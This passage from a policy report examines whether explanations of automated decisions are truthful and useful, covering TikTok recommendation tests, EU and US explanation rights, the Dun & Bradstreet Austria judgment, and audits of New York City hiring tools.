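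On this evidence, the button usually does what TikTok claims, at least while the user keeps pressing it. It may work better than the figures suggest, because the test accounts watched each video before rejecting it, which also signalled interest to TikTok. The more serious complaint is that the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Northeastern Global News asked TikTok for comment but had received no reply when it published the article in June 2026.

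### What EU law requires platforms to explain

The EU's Digital Services Act has different disclosure rules for advertisements and recommended posts. For an ad, a platform must give users meaningful information, directly accessible from the ad, about the main parameters that determined who would see it and, where applicable, how to change them. For recommended posts, the platform must describe the main parameters in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing the parameters. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.

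Platforms can satisfy the Act's rule with a general description in their terms and conditions that is the same for every user. The Act does not expressly require an explanation for each recommended post. TikTok's "Why this video" goes further than a general description, so a false reason in it is not obviously a breach of the rule.

The rule on ads is more demanding. An explanation that shows only one of three criteria, as Facebook's did in 2018, would be hard to defend as an account of the "main parameters". The generic explanations that Castleman and Korolova found would raise a newer problem if Meta used them in the EU. The rule covers what determined who saw the ad, and under AI-driven targeting that may be Meta's own system more than the advertiser's choices.

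The Act also prohibits interfaces that deceive users. Piotr Sapiezynski, a researcher on the "Not Interested" study, told Northeastern Global News that a button that does not do what it promises is a "dark pattern" and violates the Act. The principle is sound, but it would be hard to apply to this button, because his team found that the button usually reduced the unwanted videos.

Regulators have mostly pursued other issues. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for a similar failing. Its 2026 cases have focused on feed design. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a July finding against Meta over addictive features, including personalised recommendations.

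The case closest to the subject of these tests is the Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the finding concerns TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks. It does not depend on what TikTok tells users about its recommendations. Accurately telling a teenager that she was shown a video because she had watched similar ones might not help her out of the rabbit hole.

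TikTok disputes the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts it as the fifth preliminary finding against the company and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

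### Why the results may not last or apply to real users

Platforms change quickly, so test results can go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of what influences TikTok's recommendations. The work took about nine person-months. Some of the original code was missing or incomplete, and TikTok changed the structure of its website several times while they worked.

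When researchers repeated earlier studies of TikTok's feed in early 2025, they got different results. The original studies had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but now watching videos had the strongest effect. Watching more than 75 per cent of a video had previously made little further difference, whereas watching a video four times now had a strong effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the researchers had also corrected some apparent flaws in the original methods, such as accounts that watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. They also found that changing only the measure of similarity between videos could reverse a conclusion.

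Mosnar and colleagues did not repeat the test of "Why this video", so the 34 per cent figure describes TikTok as it was when Mousavi and colleagues collected their data. TikTok may have corrected the error since then.

The researchers later discovered a problem that affects sock-puppet tests more generally. When they obtained the data that TikTok held on their accounts, the viewing histories were almost exactly right, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only on the website. If a test account "likes" 50 videos and TikTok never mentions it, the explanation may look incomplete when TikTok simply has no record of the likes. Missing records can't account for the false statements about comments, because the account had not posted any.

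TikTok also banned five of the test accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the test there. Platforms have good reason to remove automated accounts, which can spread propaganda, but the bans also give them some control over who can check their explanations. A platform that detects a test account could also treat it differently without banning it.

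Test accounts imitate people poorly. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts simulated interest in a single topic, never liked or commented on anything, and rejected unwanted videos more persistently than most people would. They also didn't replace the old interest with new ones, as a real user might. The researchers therefore don't claim that the button works equally well for everyone, and they accept that users who found it useless may be right about their own feeds. Studies with volunteers are more realistic but give researchers less control, and the volunteers may be unusual, as was probably true of the co-workers and relatives in Andreou and colleagues' study.

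Cloned accounts would test explanations more rigorously than comparing the explanations with a record of the user's behaviour. A researcher could give two accounts the same history and then have only one of them comment on cooking videos. If TikTok cited comments equally often to both, its explanations would not depend on whether the user had commented. If both feeds contained about the same number of cooking videos, commenting probably had little influence, even if TikTok cited it as a reason. The researcher would need many pairs, because accounts that behave identically still get very different feeds. In Mosnar and colleagues' study, the hashtags on the videos shown to two such accounts had an average similarity of 10 per cent.

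## What people receive when they ask for an explanation

An applicant who is refused a loan can make an access request, a formal demand for her data and for information on how the bank used it. In the EU the bank has to reply, normally within a month. Researchers have measured whether people get a reply to such requests much more often than whether the reply explains anything.

### What the law entitles people to

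Three EU rights to an explanation overlap. The oldest comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the second from a new directive on consumer credit, and the third from the AI Act.

| Right | Which decisions | What a person can demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person significantly | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences | Applies since 2018 |
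| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | Member states had until 20 November 2026 to start applying it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, with significant adverse effects | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Little practical effect before December 2027 |

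The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee sign every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Having a clerk sign off therefore doesn't take the case outside the rule if the clerk nearly always follows the agency's score.

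The credit directive avoids the problem because it requires only that automated processing be involved. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, treats it as the central provision for credit scoring. But a directive takes effect through national laws, so an applicant in a country that is late in passing one may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. However, under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring at all. The article should matter more to a rejected job applicant, although a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR right.

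The starting date of Article 86 is hard to establish. The AI Act's general starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the same date for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The list of postponed provisions does not mention Article 86, but it includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

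The clause on existing systems probably matters more. Systems in service before the postponed date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a plain reading, a company that runs a hiring model today does not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation, and it may never have to if it makes no significant change to the model's design.

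American law gives refused borrowers a narrower right that is easier to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt and cannot simply tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so its guidance is not dependable, but the duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which exempts lenders that use AI.

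Two states have adopted explanation requirements that cover more than credit decisions. California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 that let people ask how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules will help few loan applicants, because the underlying law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to leave time for a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not match what people can demand there.

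### The refused phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give or extend a contract costing €10 a month to a woman identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The facts below come from the judgment.

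CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and stated that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, but this was not enough for her to understand how it arrived at the score. The information was also hard to reconcile with the refusal, because it showed that she had very good credit.

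In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. That decision became final, but the agency gave CK nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough.

She challenged the city in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

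- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law requires.

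On 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used". A company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

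Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency's single phrase gave too little detail, but the expert's list, delivered unchanged, might have failed the test by giving too much. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

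The judgment also addresses the contradiction in CK's file. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result the agency had told her about, the agency must explain how it obtained the real profile. The phrase "actually applied" thus makes faithfulness a legal requirement. CK still has no sure way to test for herself whether an explanation is faithful, because the Court did not grant her the formula or other people's scores.

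She may never see them because of trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure covers other people's personal data. An Austrian law had, as a rule, removed the right of access whenever access would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. In principle, someone who can read the formula could therefore compare it with the letter, if the authority has the staff to do so.

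### What CK could have been told

The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not draft a sample answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency's model adds points for three facts and the phone company requires 50 points. CK gets 10 for her age, 12 for her district and 20 for the time she has lived at her address, a total of 42.

| Data used | CK's record | With a different record | New total | Result |
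|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 (10 points) | 30 or over (20 points) | 52 | Contract |
| District | Low-rated (12 points) | Average-rated (22 points) | 52 | Contract |
| Time at address | 8 months (20 points) | 5 years or more (25 points) | 47 | Refusal |

The points show the arithmetic, and a letter could leave them out. It would only have to state that the agency used these three facts, that an older applicant or one from an average-rated district would have got the contract, and that a longer stay at her address would not have been enough, none of which the phrase "equal weighting" conveyed.

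The answer is useful to CK even though she can't change her age and is unlikely to move house for a phone contract. If the agency has an old address on file, she can have it corrected. If the address is right, she can ask why a phone company should refuse her because of her neighbours. Another part of Article 15 gives her the right to check the data themselves, so a full reply would also include a copy of her record.

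The judgment does not specify how many variations a company must report. The agency could mention only her age, which she can neither correct nor change, and leave out the district. Someone would also have to run each altered record through the model, as with any counterfactual. Requiring one line for every fact used would give the company less choice about what to report, but would make the letter longer when the model uses hundreds of facts.

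The agency knows how its score would change, but if the phone company sets its own cut-off, only the phone company knows whether 47 points would have been enough. In that case, neither could fill in the last column of the table alone.

### What happens when people send requests

Well before the GDPR, researchers were testing the right of access by using it themselves. For *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, Herrmann and Lindemann (2016) posed as ordinary customers of 150 smartphone apps and 120 websites popular in Germany. Fewer than half of their requests for data got a satisfactory answer. About a fifth of the website owners would also have sent the data to an impostor, so an organisation that asks for proof of identity may have good reason to, even if it appears to be stalling.

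A 2013 study by Norris and colleagues covered ten European countries. *Amplifying Privacy* (2021), which reviews it, reports that the researchers could not find out whom to ask in about 20 per cent of cases, and that less than half of the requests they did send received an adequate response. Fewer than 40 of every 100 attempts therefore succeeded, so a response rate that counts only the requests sent overstates how often people get an adequate response.

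Delays are also common. In another study that *Amplifying Privacy* reviews, 80 per cent of organisations eventually responded, but only 40 per cent did so within the legal time limit. A third of those that responded did so only after a reminder. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study in which 56 per cent of cases needed a reminder before anyone sent a non-automated answer, and 13 per cent needed more than four.

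Recent work suggests that large online services now handle data access requests fairly well. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, found that some websites still compiled the data by hand, which meant longer waits, and that only a few sent no data. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) rates the process as satisfactory for nearly all the major services it examined. The content of the replies was much more uneven, and some were so vague that the researchers could not match them with the company's own privacy policy. Comparing replies from 2018 and 2023 also revealed that Amazon and Apple had left out some data in 2018, which a person with only the 2018 reply could not have noticed.

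Van Kempen and colleagues sent access requests in late 2024 to 454 of the 543 data brokers then registered in California. *Let My Data Go* (2026) later asked 358 brokers to stop selling data and 322 to delete it. In both studies, most of the brokers that replied did so within days, but a smaller share replied in the second. This may be partly because the second study used invented identities, which lacked some of the information a broker might ask for, such as a social security number.

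These studies mainly measure whether people get their data. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence* also reviews a study by Dexe and colleagues, which offers the closest evidence on explanations. They asked seven insurers, which together held 90 to 95 per cent of the Swedish home insurance market, for meaningful information about how they set premiums. Three provided nothing about the basic workings of the insurance. Another three replied late without a legitimate reason, so only one of the seven appears to have been both informative and on time.

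Seven companies are too few to estimate a general rate, though they made up nearly the whole market. The researchers also did not establish that software alone set the premiums. If it did not, the insurers may not have owed an explanation of the logic under Article 15(1)(h). A requester faces the same obstacle, because she can't tell whether a company must explain its decision until she knows how the company made it.

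These requests also predate the 2025 judgment, so they can't show whether companies now explain more. Finding out would take a new study, which would be awkward to run. Researchers can easily invent a website user, but an invented person has no credit history on which a bank could base a refusal. The study would need people who have actually been refused and who agree to share the replies they get. For each request, it could record whether an answer came within a month, whether the answer named the data used in that person's case, and whether it gave a reason or a change that the person could check. The last two measures matter most for explainability, and the Swedish study is the only one here that comes close to them.

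Credit refusal notices in the United States would be easier to sample, because American lenders have to notify every applicant they refuse, while European companies explain themselves only to the few people who ask. An examiner with access to a lender's files could draw 200 refusals at random, rerun the model for each and count how many notices name the factors that lowered the score. Outsiders can't do this, since the notices go to individuals and nobody publishes them. Notices collected from people who complained would be a poor substitute, because people who receive confusing notices are probably more likely to complain.

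An accurate notice can still be of limited use. The applicant on £30,000 who reads "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" learns why the bank refused her, but not that £45,000 would have been enough. American law does not require the lender to work out what would have changed the decision.

### When the bank owes the answer and the vendor has it

Dun & Bradstreet produced CK's score itself, so the authority and the courts could direct their orders at the company that knew how the score worked. When a bank instead buys or rents a model from a vendor, the bank decides about the applicant and owes her the explanation, but the vendor knows what the model learned from, how it combines the inputs and where it performs badly. The applicant has no contract with the vendor and may not know its name.

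Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to close this gap by requiring the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. Günther and colleagues propose that this information could include their explanation cards, which the deployer could then use to write its explanation to the affected person. Górski points out that the developer owes this duty to the deployer, so a consumer can't invoke it directly.

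Banks must already give explanations under the GDPR, and also under the credit directive in countries that put it into effect on time. But the EU postponed Article 13, so banks' vendors do not have to supply the supporting information until December 2027, and they may never have to supply it for models already in service by then. Until a vendor is required to supply this information, a bank gets only what its contract provides.

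The information required by Article 13 also describes the system in general. A bank can learn from it that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, for example, but not why the model refused a particular one. Explaining that refusal requires both the applicant's file and the model. A bank that can send the model altered applications can produce a counterfactual itself without learning any of the vendor's secrets, so "our supplier won't tell us" is a weak excuse for that bank. The excuse is better if the vendor returns only a score, charges for each query or has replaced the model since the refusal.

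The rule on trade secrets is also harder to apply here. The Court told companies to give the protected information to an authority or a court, but a bank can't hand over a formula it has never had. Data protection authorities can demand information from the organisation responsible for the data and from any company that processes the data on its behalf. A vendor that hosts the model and runs applicants' files through it would normally count as such a processor. If the vendor only sold the bank a program to run on its own computers, the authority may be able to ask only the bank.

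A careful bank would settle this in the contract before buying. The contract could let the bank rerun past applications, require the vendor to keep old versions of the model for as long as customers can complain, and set a deadline of well under a month for the vendor's help. Without those clauses, the bank may be promising customers explanations it can't produce. An auditor could ask to see them in the contract.

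### Whether the right gives people enough

Legal scholars disagree about how useful these explanations are. Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper and the customer learns nothing she can use. Some explanations disclose only that the bank used an AI system, while others overwhelm her with formulas and weights. Even a clear attribution, such as one stating that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection, leaves her to work out whether the bank was allowed to consider her age.

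Górski therefore interprets the right to an explanation as including a legal justification. Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Judges may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but they have to justify it with reasons that others can examine, and Górski wants lenders to give such reasons too.

The credit directive supports such a demand by requiring lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A lender that marked someone down for her postcode would have to show how a postcode fits that description. Older guidance on the GDPR also offers some support. The good practice recommendations that State and colleagues cite suggest explaining why a profile is relevant to the decision, as well as how the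 company built it.

But a justification on its own would be a step backwards. A lawyer can write a respectable defence of nearly any refusal without knowing what the model did, and a letter that cites "prudent lending" would then hide the role of the postcode. The person needs the true cause first, then a justification of that cause. The Court's words "actually applied" protect disclosure of the cause, but the judgment does not clearly require a justification.

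Others are more optimistic about technical methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's provisions, including Article 86, into properties an explanation method should have, and scores existing methods against them. Methods with strong faithfulness and robustness repeatedly rank near the top. The scores could help a bank choose its tools. They do less to answer Górski, because they rate methods rather than the letters customers receive, and because the legal experts in State and colleagues' study had trouble reading a SHAP chart.

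Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation burdens individuals, who mostly lack the time and expertise to use it. They feared that people would mistake having the right for having a remedy, and they put more hope in duties that organisations must meet whether or not anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks in advance.

At the time, it was doubtful whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that legislators had moved some of the relevant promises into the non-binding preamble. They concluded that companies had no duty to provide information designed to help people exercise their other rights, or to reveal which records most influenced a decision. The 2025 judgment instead cites the preamble in support of the right and holds that the information is mainly meant to let people express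 their view and contest the decision.

The right to an explanation is now enforceable, at least in law. A national court can order a company to explain the procedure it applied, and can reject an explanation that consists only of a formula or an empty phrase. The company can no longer settle the dispute just by claiming a trade secret. The judgment may also lead companies that never appear in court to write better letters, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

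CK's experience supports Edwards and Veale. She had a data protection authority on her side, a final judgment in her favour and a lawyer, but more than five years later she was still arguing about what the agency had to tell her. Even then, the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and sent the dispute back to Vienna. Hardly anyone would do this over a €10 phone contract. Most of the lasting benefit goes to other people, who can cite the case.

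Asking for an explanation is easier when people share the work. *Amplifying Privacy* reports that people sent Facebook more than 40,000 requests for data after one campaigner published a tutorial on how to make them. The paper also examines delegated requests, in which people let someone else ask on their behalf, as a way for researchers to collect more replies. A consumer group could make such requests for a few hundred people who were refused loans, then compare the letters from one bank. If applicants with very different finances all received the same paragraph, that would be good evidence of a disclosure gap, which no applicant could have found from her own letter alone.

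## Third-party audits: access, evidence and results

A consumer group can compare the letters a bank sends to refused applicants. A third-party auditor may also be able to check each letter against the applicant's file and the model used to refuse the application. How much the audit can establish depends mainly on what the auditor can see, and the audited organisation usually has some influence over that access.

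### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor examines whether the bank's refusal letters give the real reasons. The work has six steps.

1. The auditor defines the scope: which systems, decisions and dates the audit covers. An audit of "the scoring model" could leave out the software that turns scores into letters.
2. The auditor sets the criteria. One might be that at least 95 per cent of letters name a fact that lowered the applicant's score by five points or more.
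3. The auditor and the bank agree on access to documents, the model, records and staff.
4. The auditor runs the tests, for example by changing the stated fact in a sample of applications and recording the new scores.
5. The auditor writes a report with the results, the evidence for them and anything the bank would not let it examine.
6. Someone checks later whether the bank has fixed the problems.

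The first two steps can determine the result before any testing starts. If the only criterion is that every refused applicant gets a letter, a bank that sends everyone the same false letter will pass.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish about the letters | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | How the bank says it produces reasons, and whether the letters follow its own policy | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |
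| Queries alone | Whether changing the stated fact changes the output | Whether real applicants get their decisions from the same model |
| Model internals | How the output depends on each input, and whether another reasonable method would give a different main reason | Which model and data the bank used on a given day |
| Logs and staff interviews | Which data, model version and letter belong to each case, and why the bank chose its explanation method | Whether the logs are complete and the staff candid |

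Access to a model's internals does not always let an auditor explain its decisions. An auditor can read the reasons for a loan refusal from a scorecard, but not from the billions of parameters in a large language model. A copy of a large model is useful mainly because the auditor can run any number of tests without the bank seeing them.

The auditor can test whether the copy matches the model behind the bank's real decisions by drawing 300 past refusals at random from the logs, rerunning them on the copy and comparing the scores. If 1 per cent of the bank's recorded scores came from something else, a sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect match is therefore good evidence that the copy is the right model, provided the logs are genuine. To check the logs, the auditor can ask refused applicants for their letters and look for each refusal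 in the bank's records.

Interviews are the best way to learn why the bank chose its method and whether anyone considered another. They are weaker evidence of how the model behaves, because staff may never have tested it.

### Why consistent answers do not prove an explanation true

Suppose the bank rejects every applicant from certain districts and does not want to admit it. In its rejection letters, it tells a woman who earns £30,000 that applicants need £35,000, and a man who earns £60,000 that he has not been in his job long enough. The facts in both letters are accurate and consistent with the decisions.

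*Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares an organisation that hides the real reason for a decision to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for one reason and gives another. It proves that a person with a single explanation cannot detect the lie. For example, a bank can take any refusal, construct a rule that uses only legitimate criteria and would also refuse that applicant, and give that rule as its explanation.

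Comparing several explanations can reveal a contradiction. If two applicants match on every fact a bank says it uses, and the bank refuses only the one from a low-rated district, no rule based on those facts alone can account for both decisions. But few applicants match so closely when a model uses dozens of facts, and Le Merrer and Trédan found that the chance of spotting a contradiction is low in practice.

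In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much evidence such a search needs when an auditor or a group of users collects many decisions with their explanations and checks them against each other. Most explanations are local, meaning that they hold only for people similar to the recipient, so each one can be checked only against those people's decisions. A random sample of 10,000 files will contain about ten that test an explanation covering one applicant in 1,000, but if the explanation covers one in a million, the sample has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one.

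Explanations of complicated models with many inputs tend to cover very few people, so an audit can need an impossibly large number of cases. An auditor may find no contradictions among 10,000 letters only because no letter's explanation applied to any other recipient.

An auditor with the further access needed to submit invented applications can resubmit the woman's application with a different district and the same income, instead of waiting for a matching pair. If the model now approves her, the claim that applicants need £35,000 is false. This test works only if the auditor thinks to change the district, and it fails if the model also draws on outside data that the auditor cannot set.

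The bank could also recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a different model that meets the audit's standards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them. The auditor cannot rule this out with queries alone, so it also needs the logs. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an auditor with full access may find several reasons equally true of the model. It can then report that the bank's reason is one of several true ones, which is still much more than an applicant can learn from her letter.

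### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the longest record of compulsory audits of commercial AI, although they cover bias and not explanations. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

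The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This is the threshold under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators use to identify possible discrimination. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Amendments to Illinois's human rights law, in force since January 2026, instead require notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

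Employers in New York must also give candidates a notice. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, it must state that the employer uses such a tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, what data it uses and where they come from, how long the employer keeps them, and how to ask for another process. The notice describes the system's logic only in general terms, so a rejected candidate might learn that the tool assessed her "communication skills", but not how she scored or whether the score led to her rejection.

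### What a search of employers' websites found

In late 2023, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3 per cent) had posted a notice.

These percentages are not compliance rates, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. American federal agencies have similar freedom when they decide whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision.

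Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a missing website notice whether an employer has broken the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have concluded that the law does not cover the way it uses one, or may have sent the notice to candidates by email or post, as the law permits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. But an employer may also have committed a breach, for example by running an audit, disliking the results and keeping them private.

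Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a researcher can count the employers that comply but not those that do not. The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all 391 employers used tools that the law covers, to 100 per cent, if only the 18 with published audits did. Further searching would not narrow that range, because it would not reveal how each employer uses its tools.

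Employers also have reasons to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An audit with poor results, however, could help someone bring a larger discrimination case. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but candidates can rarely complain about a tool they don't know about.

A law that required audited explanations would have the same problem if organisations could decide for themselves whether it applied. One remedy is to make every employer, including those that believe they are exempt, file a short statement. A regulator could then check a random sample of the exemptions.

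### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one of these audits. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 used software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

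Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers put their audits in privacy policies or individual job advertisements. Others replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results unless someone had saved a copy. The researchers lost one report this way before they had archived it. Audits that are removed after a year are of little use to candidates who want to challenge older decisions.

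In the smaller set of 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, which looked reassuring. But employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them, so the ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Gerchick and colleagues also found that the audits were often poor evidence.

Many lacked data on applicants' sex or ethnicity. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also processed 20 people of unknown sex and advanced four of them. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 44 of 120 women, and their impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.73. If all were men, it rises to 0.89. A report that leaves these people out cannot show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the possible effects of missing data, they found that tools could often fail the rule.

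Combining data across jobs can also hide disparities. Suppose an employer uses one tool for engineers and sales staff, with 100 men and 100 women applying for each job. The tool advances 50 men and 25 women for engineering, and 25 men and 50 women for sales. Overall it advances 75 of each, a ratio of 1, although women are half as likely as men to advance in engineering. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

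For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to measure the share of each group that scores above the median. Groups could be equal on this measure but very unequal in the top 10 per cent, which matters if an employer interviews only those applicants. Some audits also used "test data" that did not come from the employer's real applicants.

Auditors did not always have much choice. Wright and colleagues point out that most employers lease their tools, and neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. An auditor of a bank's explanations would face the same difficulty if the model came from an outside supplier. If a law gives duties only to the deployer, the auditor will have to work with whatever the deployer can supply, so the law should also require the developer to give the auditor access.

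### When the state checked the city

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined how well the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. This audit is separate from the Comptroller's audits of the city's own use of AI.

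*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. One company may account for several instances, so the figure does not show that more than half of the companies broke the law. The violations are also only "potential", for the reasons that Wright and colleagues give. Still, a few borderline cases cannot explain so large a gap, and the city had evidently applied a much looser check.

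According to the announcement of the audit, as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A review that starts from published documents will find mistakes in them but will tend to miss the employers that published nothing, which are the ones an enforcement agency most needs to find.

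The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a November 2026 alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department generally under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Repeating the state's check on a new sample of companies would show whether enforcement of the hiring law has improved.

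### Audits of online platforms in the EU

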